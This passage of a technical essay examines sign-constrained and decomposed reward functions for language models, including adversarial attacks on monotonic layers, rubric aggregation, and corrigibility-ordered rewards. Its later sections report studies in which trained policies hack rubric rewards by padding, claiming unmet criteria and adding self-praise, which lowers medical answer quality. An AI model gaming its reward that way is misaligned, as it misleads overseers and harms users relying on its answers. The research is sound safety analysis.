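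That is still a large difference, and 100 test articles are enough to rule out luck in the choice of articles. The monotonic model starts with a higher loss, so a 10% rise requires a larger absolute increase, but this explains little of the difference. Its loss rose by only 0.14 on average, compared with 0.35 for the ordinary model. However, the published figures come from a single training run of each model. Cooper and colleagues repeated the attack with two more random seeds and got identical results. They take this as evidence of stability, but more likely the attack has no random step.

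The paper also says that monotonicity protects against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce content it would normally refuse. Its experiments did not test this because they did not measure harmful output. A successful attack in these experiments made the model worse at predicting a news summary.

### Robust, or just hard to attack?

Cooper and colleagues attribute the result to monotonic layers weakening the gradients that HotFlip uses. If the activation function inside g levels off for large inputs, as a sigmoid does, units with large inputs contribute almost nothing to the gradient. Because the weights are nonnegative, raising the scores further can't move these units off the flat part of the curve. The attack then has less information about which words to replace.

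This explanation depends on the activation in g leveling off at high values. The paper doesn't name that activation, and ReLU, which the original T5 uses, doesn't level off.

Even if the explanation is right, it doesn't show that the model is robust. An attack that follows gradients can also fail because the gradients are uninformative, even though damaging word changes exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine published defenses for image classifiers and found that seven relied on this effect. Its attacks broke six of those completely and the other partly.

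An even closer precedent is a defense that deliberately pushed a network's units onto the flat parts of their activation curves. Brendel and Bethge (2017) reproduced it in *Comment on Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, and the network kept 96.6% accuracy under a simple attack. When they computed the gradients in a more stable way, its accuracy fell to 1.7%.

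An attack that doesn't need the model's gradients would be a better test. Cooper and colleagues searched for short phrases that would raise the loss when added to the start of any article, but the phrases raised it by less than 1% on all three models, too little to show whether monotonicity helped. Another option is to find damaging word changes on the ordinary model and apply them to the monotonic one. Their paper describes a test of this kind for the added phrases but gives no results. Even passing a few such tests wouldn't prove that monotonicity helped. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) shows that the usual warning signs don't catch every defense that depends on weak gradients.

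The formula for the update gives another reason for doubt. If every score in s rises by at least zero, by amounts δ, then

s + δ + g(s + δ) ≥ s + g(s) + δ.

So the scores after the layer also rise by at least δ. An ordinary feed-forward layer can shrink such a change, but this one can only preserve or amplify it. The design by Nolte and colleagues gets its robustness from the separate limit on the network's slopes, not from monotonicity.

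Imposing that kind of limit on a whole language model reduces its accuracy. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) reports a transformer with 145 million parameters whose output always changes by less than ten times the change in its input. It reached 21% accuracy on internet text, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. Matching the ordinary model's accuracy required raising the limit to 10²⁶⁴, which is too large to be a useful guarantee.

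### Whether the signs made the difference

Cooper and colleagues write that their results isolate monotonicity as a cause of the robustness, but their new layers also differ from the old ones in several other ways. The new layers don't use the pretrained feed-forward weights, start with almost no effect on the hidden state, and can change it only along as many directions as A has rows, a number the paper doesn't give. If that number is small, most of the hidden state passes through every feed-forward layer unchanged, which might affect how the model responds to altered words regardless of the weights' signs.

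Cooper and colleagues don't report a control model that keeps the new layers but lets the weights in g take either sign. If such a model were just as hard to attack, the nonnegative weights couldn't be why the constrained model resists attack.

*MonoCon*, the 2025 experiment that put a monotonic network on top of a pretrained image network, did include this control. The table gives its results on CIFAR-100. Accuracy is the share of images classified correctly from their five nearest neighbors. Reconstruction error measures how poorly the main patterns of variation in the training images reproduce the features of new images.

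| Version | Accuracy | Effective dimensions | Reconstruction error (× 10⁻³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added network | 77.75% | 125 | 6.40 |
| Added network, weights of any sign | 78.32% | 78 | 4.15 |
| Added network, monotonic | 77.01% | 14 | 4.13 |

*MonoCon* uses "robustness" to mean low reconstruction error, which is unrelated to resisting an attacker. By this measure, the monotonic version is about 1.5 times as robust as the original image network. The control without sign constraints does almost as well, so the table is not evidence that the constraints caused the lower error.

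The constraint seems to explain the compactness. When *MonoCon* cut the features down to 16 dimensions, the most similar image was in the same class 74.2% of the time for the monotonic version, compared with 58.6% for the control. Features this compact could be valuable for storing and searching large image collections.

The results for language were similar but lack figures for a control. A monotonic network on top of a sentence encoder reduced the effective dimensions from 292 to 86 and the reconstruction error from 9.74 to 6.92. Its score on a sentence similarity test fell slightly, from 81.78 to 81.25. On CIFAR-100, adding a second hidden layer to the monotonic network compressed the features too much and caused a large drop in accuracy. T5-small has 12 feed-forward layers, but the h term in Cooper and colleagues' update lets information bypass each one.

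As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of either experiment or tested Cooper and colleagues' layers in a larger language model. Zhang and Alanwar's study uses a far larger model, with 72 billion parameters, but its monotonic part only converts an extracted number into a label.

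## Rewards built from separate signed terms

In language model training, a sign constraint is easiest to apply in the last step of the reward, where several scores become one number, because scores, unlike text, have a natural order. An ordinary reward model has no such step. It returns only a single number, such as 2.7, so nobody can tell how much of it comes from accuracy and how much from length.

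A decomposed reward gives each consideration its own named score and combines the scores with an explicit aggregation rule, usually a weighted sum. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the reward for a response y to a prompt x as

r(x, y) = Σₖ wₖ sₖ(x, y),

where sₖ is the score on criterion k and wₖ is its weight. Wanted properties get positive weights and faults get negative ones, which makes the reward monotonic in the scores once those for faults are reversed.

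### Scoring one response against a rubric

Suppose someone who takes a blood thinner asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache. The response warns about bleeding and suggests calling a pharmacist, but then recommends a dose anyway. A judge model, which is a language model that grades responses, checks it against a rubric with four criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Met? | Contribution |
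|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that the combination raises the risk of bleeding | 5 | Yes | 5 |
| Advises asking a doctor or pharmacist | 3 | Yes | 3 |
| Names a safer painkiller | 2 | No | 0 |
| Recommends a dose of ibuprofen | −4 | Yes | −4 |

The contributions add up to 4. Rubrics for different prompts have different maximums, so developers often normalize the total. Dividing by the sum of the positive weights, which is 10 here, gives a reward of 0.4 out of a possible 1. An auditor can see what would improve the response. Naming a safer painkiller would raise the reward to 0.6, and leaving out the dose would raise it to 0.8.

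The choice of denominator can reverse every sign in the rubric, even when each weight has the sign its author intended. Suppose the developer divides by the sum of all the weights instead, and the penalty is −12 rather than −4. The weights then sum to −2, so a perfect response gets 10 / (−2) = −5, while a response that only recommends a dose gets −12 / (−2) = 6.

A developer can avoid negative weights by rewarding the absence of a fault instead of penalizing the fault. For example, "recommends a dose" with a weight of −4 becomes "doesn't recommend a dose" with a weight of 4. Before normalization, this change adds 4 points to the score of every response to the prompt, so their order stays the same.

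Under some aggregation rules, raising one score can lower the total reward. Shan and Shao list methods that multiply the scores of successive steps, learn how to combine scores, or combine them implicitly. Multiplication is safe only if no score is negative. If one score is −1, raising another from −2 to 1 lowers the product from 2 to −1. In implicit aggregation, a judge model reads the whole rubric and returns a single grade, so it could give a lower grade to a response that meets one more criterion.

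### Forecasts for each kind of reward

Reinforcement learning researchers were decomposing rewards before rubrics became common. Many agents keep a forecast Q(s, a) of the total future reward after taking action a in situation s. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis and colleagues (2019) split this forecast into one part for each kind of reward:

Q(s, a) = Σ꜀ Q꜀(s, a).

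Suppose a delivery robot chooses between two routes and has these forecasts:

| | Delivery | Energy | Collisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 9 | −2 | −4 | 3 |
| Long route | 8 | −6 | −1 | 1 |
| Difference | 1 | 4 | −3 | 2 |

The last row shows why the robot takes the shortcut, and that it accepts a higher risk of collisions by doing so. Juozapaitis and colleagues shorten such explanations by finding the fewest advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. Here the energy saving alone is enough, because 4 is more than 3.

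The forecasts add up only if they all describe the same future behavior. Each forecast is therefore trained on the assumption that the robot will next take the action with the highest total, not the action that is best for that kind of reward alone.

The developer fixes the signs of the rewards, so a collision can only subtract points. But the forecasts are learned, so a network might predict an impossible positive total from collisions unless its output layer rules out positive numbers.

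*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson et al., 2019) tested whether these forecasts help people understand an agent's decisions. The study showed 124 non-experts an agent playing a simple strategy game and assessed how well each person understood its decisions. One group saw bars with the forecast for each kind of reward, another saw maps of the parts of the screen that most affected the agent, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Only the group that saw both understood the agent significantly better than the group that saw neither. With about 31 people per group, the study could have missed a moderate benefit from the bars alone, but it gives little support to the idea that listing the reward terms is enough to make an agent understandable.

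### Mixing weights that can't be negative

*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) described ArmoRM, an early design for language models. An 8-billion-parameter language model reads the prompt and the response, and a linear layer turns its final hidden state into 19 scores for attributes such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A second network, called a gate, sets the weights for these scores based only on the prompt. It can emphasize safety for a dangerous question and correctness for a math problem. The gate ends in a softmax, so its weights are never negative and always sum to 1.

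Since the gate doesn't take the response as input, every response to a prompt gets the same weights. A higher correctness score therefore can't lower the reward if the other 18 scores stay the same.

Verbosity is an exception. Most of the scores tended to rise with it, so nonnegative weights would have favored long responses. Wang and colleagues therefore replaced each score rᵢ with

rᵢ − λᵢ r_verbosity,

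and chose λᵢ so that the adjusted score had no correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset. Suppose the gate gives helpfulness a weight of 0.6 and correctness 0.4, with λ values of 0.5 and 0.3. The net weight on verbosity is then −(0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.3) = −0.42. An auditor who looked only at the gate's weights would conclude that no attribute can count against a response. The sign of the net weight also comes from the data. If the attributes that the gate emphasized had tended to fall with verbosity, it would have been positive.

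ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. A standard reward model built on the same language model scored 83.6. These results show that ArmoRM's 19 scores together predict preferences well, but RewardBench doesn't test whether the score named "honesty" measures honesty.

An auditor can record the gate's weights for any prompt but can't easily predict them for the next one. *ENCORE* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) criticizes gating networks for this lack of transparency and uses the same weights for every prompt. Its reward model scores responses on ten safety rules. Each rule's weight is proportional to exp(−H/2), where H is the entropy of the rule's ratings, which is high when the ratings are spread evenly over the scale. The weights can't be negative, and rules with more evenly spread ratings count for less. On one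 dataset, the correlation between a rule's entropy and its accuracy in picking the response that people preferred was −0.96.

Entropy doesn't measure direction, though. If a judge model misread a rule and gave its highest ratings to the worst responses, the entropy and the weight would be the same as if it had rated them correctly. The method gives every rule a positive weight, whether or not the weight should be positive.

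### A penalty with an adjustable weight

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) scores helpfulness and harm separately. Annotators ranked pairs of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed response can rank higher for helpfulness but lower for harmlessness. Annotators also marked a response as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. Dai and colleagues used these judgments to train a reward model R for helpfulness and a cost model C, which should be positive for harmful responses and negative for harmless ones.

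They then trained the policy to be as helpful as possible while keeping the average of C + d at or below zero, where d is a safety margin. To do this, they maximized

R − λC, with λ ≥ 0,

and adjusted λ during training. It rises when the average cost is over the limit and falls when there is room to spare. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a version for models that also take images, updates the logarithm of λ instead of λ itself. This guarantees the sign, because a number with a logarithm is always positive.

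With λ fixed, a higher cost can never raise the reward of an equally helpful response. But the value of λ can change which response the training favors. Suppose a refusal has R = −1 and C = −2, and a detailed harmful response has R = 3 and C = 2. When λ is 0.5, the refusal gets 0 points and the harmful response gets 2. When λ is 2, the refusal gets 3 and the harmful response gets −1. Both rankings satisfy the sign constraint because one response is more helpful and the other is less harmful. An auditor therefore needs a record of λ at every step to know what the training rewarded.

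The limit on harm also applies only to the average. If nine responses have a cost of −1 and a tenth has a cost of 8, the average is −0.1, which is within the limit when d is zero. Dai and colleagues first wrote the limit as a condition on every response, but found this hard to enforce with reinforcement learning. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two later methods with stronger conditions. HC-RLHF requires high confidence that the policy is within the limit, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs.

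The sign convention for d differs between papers. Dai and colleagues add d to the cost, so a higher d makes the limit stricter. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) presents the same method but requires the average cost to be at most d, so a higher d makes the limit more lenient.

### Fitting weights to 89 behaviors

In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) tried to build a reward that covers nearly everything a developer might care about. They started from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, a long document about how the models should behave, and had Claude turn it into a rubric with 329 items. Each item measures one behavior, and a higher score always means more of it. They split feedback into two items, one for being too harsh and one for being too soft. On a single scale from harsh to soft, the best value would be in the middle, so neither a positive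 nor a negative weight would be right.

Gaebler and colleagues tested three open models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B, on 89 of the items, mostly ones whose scores varied enough to be informative. Each model scored a set of responses on every item and separately ranked the responses by how well they followed the constitution. For each model, the researchers then fitted a weighted sum of the item scores to about 800 of these rankings.

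An auditor can read all 89 weights and find one whose sign conflicts with the constitution. The constitution discourages sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, but the reward fitted to Gemma's rankings gave it a positive weight. The weight was close to zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. Gaebler and colleagues treat Gemma's weight as an unintended incentive, and earlier research had found that preference data can favor sycophancy. But with 89 overlapping items and 800 rankings, a weight can also take an unexpected sign because it offsets another item's weight, as with the two counts of missed payments in the credit example.

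Gaebler and colleagues also fitted a version with sign constraints. They required weights of at least zero for desirable behaviors and at most zero for undesirable ones, but left two items about political arguments unconstrained. The rankings then determined only how much each constrained behavior counted. The constraint stops the reward from encouraging sycophancy, but it doesn't create a penalty. If sycophancy were the only item with the wrong sign, the best constrained fit would set its weight to zero. As with asthma in the pneumonia example, the constraint would also hide the wrong sign from an auditor.

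The researchers changed the weight by hand to get a penalty. They scored several responses to each prompt with the new reward and fine-tuned the model on the highest-scoring ones. They then asked the model to rate the same piece of writing for a user who liked it and for one who disliked it. A heavier penalty on sycophancy made the two ratings more similar, even for a type of writing that wasn't in the training data.

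Other weights also had the expected effects. Shifting weight from liberal to conservative arguments made responses more conservative, including on political topics left out of the training. Raising the weight on helpfulness made responses more helpful and also more harmful, which isn't surprising because the prompts came from cases where the more helpful response was the less safe one. These results are better evidence than a benchmark score that the terms are informative, because they link each weight to a change in behavior. The evidence is limited, however, because there was one training run per setting, another AI model graded most of the results, and choosing among fixed candidates gives a model much less opportunity for reward hacking than reinforcement learning does.

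The main results were similar without the sign constraints. In one experiment, the researchers altered preference labels to favor job recommendations that matched gender stereotypes. Models trained with ordinary neural reward models picked up the bias, whereas those trained with the rubric changed little, with or without sign constraints. The choice of terms mattered more than their signs in that experiment, because the rubric had an item for treating people differently by gender but none for which gender was favored, so the reward could not directly favor the stereotype.

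### Thousands of learned features

Instead of writing criteria, a developer can look for terms inside the reward model. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, call their version SARM. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a very large set. For a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, SARM has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any response. The reward is

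r = Σᵢ wᵢ zᵢ,

where zᵢ is the strength of feature i and training on preference pairs sets the weights. GPT-4o then reads the passages that activate a feature and writes a label for it.

An auditor can list the active features behind any reward, along with their labels and weights. The signs make sense in the examples Zhang and colleagues give. A feature labeled as calculations and programming has a weight of 0.0008, and one labeled as harmful actions and advice has a weight of −0.0009. But these signs came from training, and no rule enforces them. To enforce them, someone would have to decide the right sign for each of tens of thousands of features.

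The labels are also rough. The passages for a feature labeled "ethical considerations" include the stock closing "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask," so the positive weight on that feature rewards a polite ending as well as ethical content. Only the 192 strongest features can be active at once, so a feature that becomes active can switch off another. An auditor therefore can't assume that the rest of the sum stays the same when one feature changes.

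There is some evidence that the features are useful. When Zhang and colleagues changed the weight of one safety feature, rewards for safe responses to safety prompts rose and other rewards barely changed. Using readable terms also didn't reduce accuracy in this case. SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, while a conventional reward model with more parameters scored 71.8. With a randomly initialized layer in place of the pretrained features, SARM scored 68.4.

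### Terms that nothing else can offset

In the painkiller example, the response that recommended a dose got a reward of 0.4. A safer response that only advised asking a pharmacist would get 0.3. The weighted sum lets success on some criteria make up for failure on another. A developer who never wants to allow this can rank the terms in a lexicographic order, so that a lower term matters only when all higher terms are tied.

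*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for ranking moral requirements, so that a robot told to fetch coffee by car would have to satisfy "don't kill" before the coffee counted at all. The paper acknowledges that this approach becomes much harder to apply when instructions are vague and outcomes are uncertain.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) shows that if a strict ranking treats one outcome as infinitely bad, a rational agent first minimizes the probability of that outcome and then maximizes its expected utility given that it doesn't happen. Such an agent would choose a useless plan with a 1.0000% risk of the outcome over a very useful plan with a 1.0001% risk.

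*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gets a similar effect from an ordinary weighted sum. The agent's reward has five terms, listed from largest weight to smallest: waiting for human approval, keeping its off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. All the weights are positive, and further inequalities make the gaps between them large enough that lower terms can't outweigh a violation of a higher one.

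For example, suppose the task reward is between −1 and 1, and every irreversible action scores −0.5 or lower on the fourth term. The weights 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1 then satisfy all of Nayebi's inequalities. Waiting for approval scores 1 on the first term and acting without it scores −1, so waiting earns 20 more points on that term after weighting. By not waiting, the agent could gain at most 12 points on truthfulness, 5 on irreversible effects and 2 on the task, or 19 in total. This total leaves out the off-switch term, so the comparison assumes that waiting never scores worse than acting on that term.

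An auditor can check the signs and the gaps with a few lines of arithmetic. But the argument works only because the first term is always either −1 or 1. If a learned scorer can return any value in between, a drop of 0.05 in that term lowers the total reward by only half a point, and a better task reward can make up for that.

A strict ranking has the opposite weakness, because the smallest error in the top score can decide the outcome. Gaebler and colleagues tried a strict ranking by giving sycophancy an infinite penalty. They picked the candidates with the lowest sycophancy score and used the rest of the reward only to break ties. The trained models still responded somewhat to the user's opinion. The researchers attribute this partly to grading errors, since the more sycophantic of two responses sometimes gets the lower sycophancy score.

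Nayebi also proves a bound for learned terms, but it requires great accuracy. With the weights above, the probability of a violation is at most 3.2 × (planning error + 4 × scoring error). Even with perfect planning, the total score, which ranges from −29 to 17, must never be off by more than 0.0008 to keep this bound below 1%. Multiplying all the weights by ten doesn't help, because the errors grow in proportion. The abstract describes the scoring error as a mean squared error, but the theorem requires a limit on the largest error in any situation, which testing can't establish.

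The theorem for longer tasks has a stricter condition. It uses a discount factor γ, which is the value of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. It also uses three safety margins, each of which must be larger than

2Mγ / (1 − γ),

where M is the sum of the first four weights plus the weighted maximum of the task reward. The third margin is always smaller than the fourth weight, which is itself less than a quarter of M. The condition can therefore hold only if γ/(1 − γ) is below 1/8, which means that γ is below 1/9. An agent that plans over many steps usually needs a discount factor close to 1. Widening the gaps between the weights doesn't get around this, since M grows as well.

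### The network behind the scores

In all of these designs for language models, the sign guarantees cover only how the scores affect the reward, and an unconstrained network usually computes the scores. A positive weight on a helpfulness score doesn't guarantee that a more helpful response gets a higher score. Adding a false claim to a response could raise its helpfulness score, and so its reward, without violating any constraint.

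The signs of the weights don't by themselves rule out any reward function. A developer could take a reward model that favors flattery, rename its output "helpfulness" and give it a weight of 1. The weight is nonnegative, but the function rewards exactly the same responses as before. Training each score on human ratings of the named quality makes such a mismatch less likely, but that assurance comes from the ratings, not the sign. A score can also contain information that its name doesn't suggest, as the bone-spur scores did in the X-ray example.

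An auditor might try to explain the scores by looking inside the network. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, tested one way of doing this, called linear attribution, on ArmoRM and on Skywork, a reward model with a single output. In both models, the final hidden state is the sum of what each layer adds, and the last step is linear, so the reward can be split exactly into one contribution per layer. Nadaf compared these contributions with a causal test, which replaces a layer's activity on the preferred response with its activity on the rejected one and measures how much the reward changes.

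The two methods disagreed. For one pair of responses, Skywork's last feed-forward layer made the largest contribution, 5.6 points, but replacing its activity had almost no effect. Replacing the first feed-forward layer's activity changed the reward by 30 points. Across the 64 attention and feed-forward layers of each model, the average rank correlation between contribution and causal effect was −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM. Nadaf's explanation is that other parts of the network can compensate for a late layer, while the rest of the network depends on the early ones. The comparison used only three pairs of responses per model, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the correlations should have been higher if contributions reliably identified the important layers.

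Nadaf's result is about layers, not named reward terms. Removing a term from the final weighted sum changes the reward by exactly that term's contribution, because no computation comes afterwards. The list of contributions therefore accurately shows how the scores were combined into a reward. It doesn't show how the model scored the text, and the layer contributions that might have shown this turned out to be unreliable.

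A program can measure some criteria without a network, such as how many tests a piece of code passes or whether a response is under 200 words. A positive weight on the number of tests passed then guarantees something about the code itself, though only as much as the tests cover. No such program exists for qualities such as honesty and tact, but an auditor can make a response worse in one known way, for example by inserting a false statement, and check whether the right score falls.

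## How a policy exploits a monotonic reward

Adding text to a message can't lower its score under a monotonic spam filter, so a spammer can't evade the filter by padding. A language model in training is optimized for a high score, so the same guarantee means padding can't reduce its reward.

If every criterion in a rubric has a positive weight and asks the response to mention something, adding text can raise the score and can't lower it unless the new text spoils something already there. Criteria against errors or irrelevant material would penalize padding, as the penalty for recommending ibuprofen did in the earlier rubric, but many rubrics contain few such criteria.

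### Credit for things the response doesn't contain

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to answer medical and scientific questions. Every weight in their rubrics was positive. They used a language model to sort about 13,000 criteria by type, and 90.2% of the weight was on criteria that require something to be present, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% was on criteria that check whether a claim is correct or that forbid something.

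Each training run used one judge model, either GPT-4o-mini, which is cheap and fairly inaccurate, or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the policy's responses to 300 test prompts against the same rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria for which the policy had just started to get credit, and called a new credit incorrect if all three panel models rejected it. The table gives the share of new credits, by weight, that were incorrect.

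| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, about two thirds of the new credit was for criteria that the responses didn't meet. The judge would have looked much safer in a test before training, since it wrongly accepted only about 10% of all the criteria it checked on the untrained model's medical responses. The two figures have different denominators, but the gap is large, probably because training reinforces responses that the judge wrongly credits.

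The judge made three kinds of errors, each roughly a third of the total. It accepted responses that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for claims that the responses never stated, or accepted a related topic in place of the required one. GPT-OSS-120B made these errors about a seventh as often. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak judge about as much as the small policy did.

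The panel's verdicts are only a better estimate of quality, since nobody knows the true quality of these responses. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by deliberately adding a flaw to the reward. They added 0.5 to a judge's score whenever a response had one chosen feature, such as certain words, a blessing or self-praise. In six of eight settings, the policy learned to produce the feature while the judge's score without the bonus stalled or fell. Exploitation began between steps 68 and 478, and it began earlier for features that good responses already tended to have.

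The damage also appeared on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. The untrained model scored 42.8, a model trained without any bonus scored 47.4, and one trained with a bonus for self-praise scored 36.1. The reward was monotonic in both the judge's score and the bonus, and the policy raised the bonus, which was easier to raise.

### A better judge doesn't fix the rubric

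An accurate judge doesn't solve the whole problem. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this with the medical model they had trained using GPT-OSS-120B. When the panel models were given the rubric, they preferred the trained model's responses to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same models preferred the original model's responses on 78.4%.

Without the rubric, the panel rated the trained model 1.07 points higher for completeness on a scale from 1 to 7, but 0.85 points lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness. Its responses had become 2.8 times as long. The share of criteria it met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for those that require something to be present, but fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for those that check correctness or forbid something.

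The judges without the rubric had instructions that favored shorter responses, though. They had to rate conciseness and score a long response with several errors below a short, accurate one, so a reader who wanted a thorough answer might have disagreed with some of their verdicts. They also had to count false claims, and a longer response has more room for them. Still, a patient who reads more false claims is worse off, even if the share of false claims hasn't changed.

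### Eight easy criteria against a vital one

A rubric can also include the most important quality and still score a response that lacks it above one that has it. Suppose a parent describes symptoms that mean a baby needs emergency care. The vital criterion, with a weight of 3, is telling the parent to go to the hospital now. Eight easy criteria, such as advice on fluids and rest, have a weight of 1 each. Answer A meets all the easy criteria but misses the vital one, so it scores 8 out of 11. Answer B meets the vital criterion and four of the easy ones, so it scores 7.

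| | Vital criterion | Easy criteria 1–4 | Easy criteria 5–8 | Weighted sum | Grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | Missed | Met | Met | 8/11 | 4/11 |
| Answer B | Met | Met | Missed | 7/11 | 7/11 |

Response A scores higher than B under the weighted sum. The last column uses a different aggregation rule, which groups the vital criterion with easy criteria 1–4 and puts the other four in a second group. A response gets a group's full weight if it meets every criterion in the group and nothing otherwise, so B scores higher under this rule.

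Both rules are monotonic. They can still disagree because A and B are incomparable, so monotonicity doesn't choose between them.

The scores also depend on how the criteria are grouped. If the vital criterion were grouped with easy criteria 5–8 instead, neither answer would complete that group, and both would score 4/11.

Grouping changes which improvements pay. Suppose the policy meets the vital criterion 10% of the time and each easy one 90% of the time, independently. Under the weighted sum, raising a criterion's probability by one percentage point adds 3/11 = 0.27 points to the expected reward for the vital criterion and 1/11 = 0.09 for an easy one. In a group, a criterion pays only when all the others in the group hold:

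- The vital criterion pays 7/11 × 0.9⁴ = 0.42.
- An easy criterion in the same group pays 7/11 × 0.1 × 0.9³ = 0.05.
- An easy criterion in the other group pays 4/11 × 0.9³ = 0.27.

The reward for easy content therefore decreases in the group with the vital criterion but triples in the other group. Developers who use this rule should avoid groups that contain only easy criteria.

### Changing only the aggregation

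*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) compared rules like these by training Qwen3-4B, another small open model, on medical rubrics. It measured coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's own criteria for each conversation, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians agreed on and that were held out from training, such as whether the response states an emergency referral clearly.

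Training on the weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever," the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters. It failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was that the advice to see a doctor shouldn't get lost in a long text.

| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
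| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the response limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Weighted sum, triple weight on critical criteria | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Groups in which every criterion must hold, original wording | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall grade for the whole checklist | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Rewritten groups with partial credit | 35.1 | 36.3 |

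Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. The full method also rewrites each group as a short description and adds a failure clause, which cancels the group's credit under a named condition, such as delaying urgent care. Its score of 36.8 differs from the simpler versions' scores by no more than the variation between training runs, which was two or three points.

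The study also tested several other explanations for the fall in appropriateness:

- **Length.** Halving the response limit made answers 42% shorter but barely changed appropriateness.
- **The judge.** A model from a different company, GPT-5.6-luna, ranked the methods almost identically. Two judges that saw no rubric also preferred the untrained model to the one trained on the weighted sum, in 66% and 94% of the pairs they decided.
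- **The data.** Fine-tuning on sample responses that came with the rubric data, without reinforcement learning, raised appropriateness to 66.3.
- **Drift from the original model.** A penalty for moving away from the starting model restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to stop the model from learning much at all.

Tripling the weight of critical criteria didn't help either, probably because the other criteria still outweighed them. The researchers tagged 13.5% of the criteria as critical and removed duplicates and formatting criteria from the reward. If a checklist starts with 30 equally weighted criteria, the four critical ones would then be worth 12 points and the rest about 20. A policy can ignore the critical criteria and make up the lost points elsewhere, unless the critical criteria outweigh all the others combined.

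These results support the claim that compensation causes the damage, but they aren't evidence for monotonicity. The single overall grade did as well as the best monotonic reward, even though it isn't guaranteed to be monotonic. The stricter rule that every criterion must hold wasn't necessary, because partial credit within rewritten groups worked about as well. In all of the better rewards, no criterion earns points on its own.

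None of them brought appropriateness back to the untrained model's 54.1. The reward still sums the groups' scores, so a policy can make up for failing one group by scoring well on others. Responses under the full method were about three times as long as the untrained model's. With the weighted sum, appropriateness fell by 11.2 points in science and 7.1 in dialogue but rose by 16.0 in writing. Grouping the original criteria recovered only about 3 of the points lost in science.

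The physicians wrote the appropriateness criteria, and a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, applied them. On a separate set of graded responses, the model agreed with physicians slightly less than they agreed with one another (0.62 against 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement). The model is accurate enough to make a 28-point drop convincing, but not a difference of one or two points.

An auditor can look for the incentive before any training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical questions and recorded how the weighted-sum reward changed. Naming one more checklist item, without discussing it, raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as harmless rewording changed it. Recommending a needless, high-risk test did not lower the reward, because there was no criterion against it.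 When the reward included failure clauses, the same recommendation lowered it by 5.8 points.

### Qualities that the reward leaves out

Grouping doesn't protect a quality that no criterion mentions. *RubricArmor* gives the example of a response that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The rubric checks only the capital, so the response gets full reward. The reward neither encourages nor discourages this error. An omission becomes more harmful when the policy can raise its reward by sacrificing the omitted quality.

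Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved that such sacrifices can be arbitrarily costly, even when every sign in the reward is correct. Their model describes the world by a list of attributes and assumes the following:

- People's true utility is continuous and strictly increases with every attribute.
- The reward is continuous and strictly increases with some of the attributes, but ignores at least one.
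- Resources are scarce. Every attribute costs something, the total cost strictly increases with each attribute, and it can't exceed a fixed budget.
- Each attribute has a floor below which it can't go.
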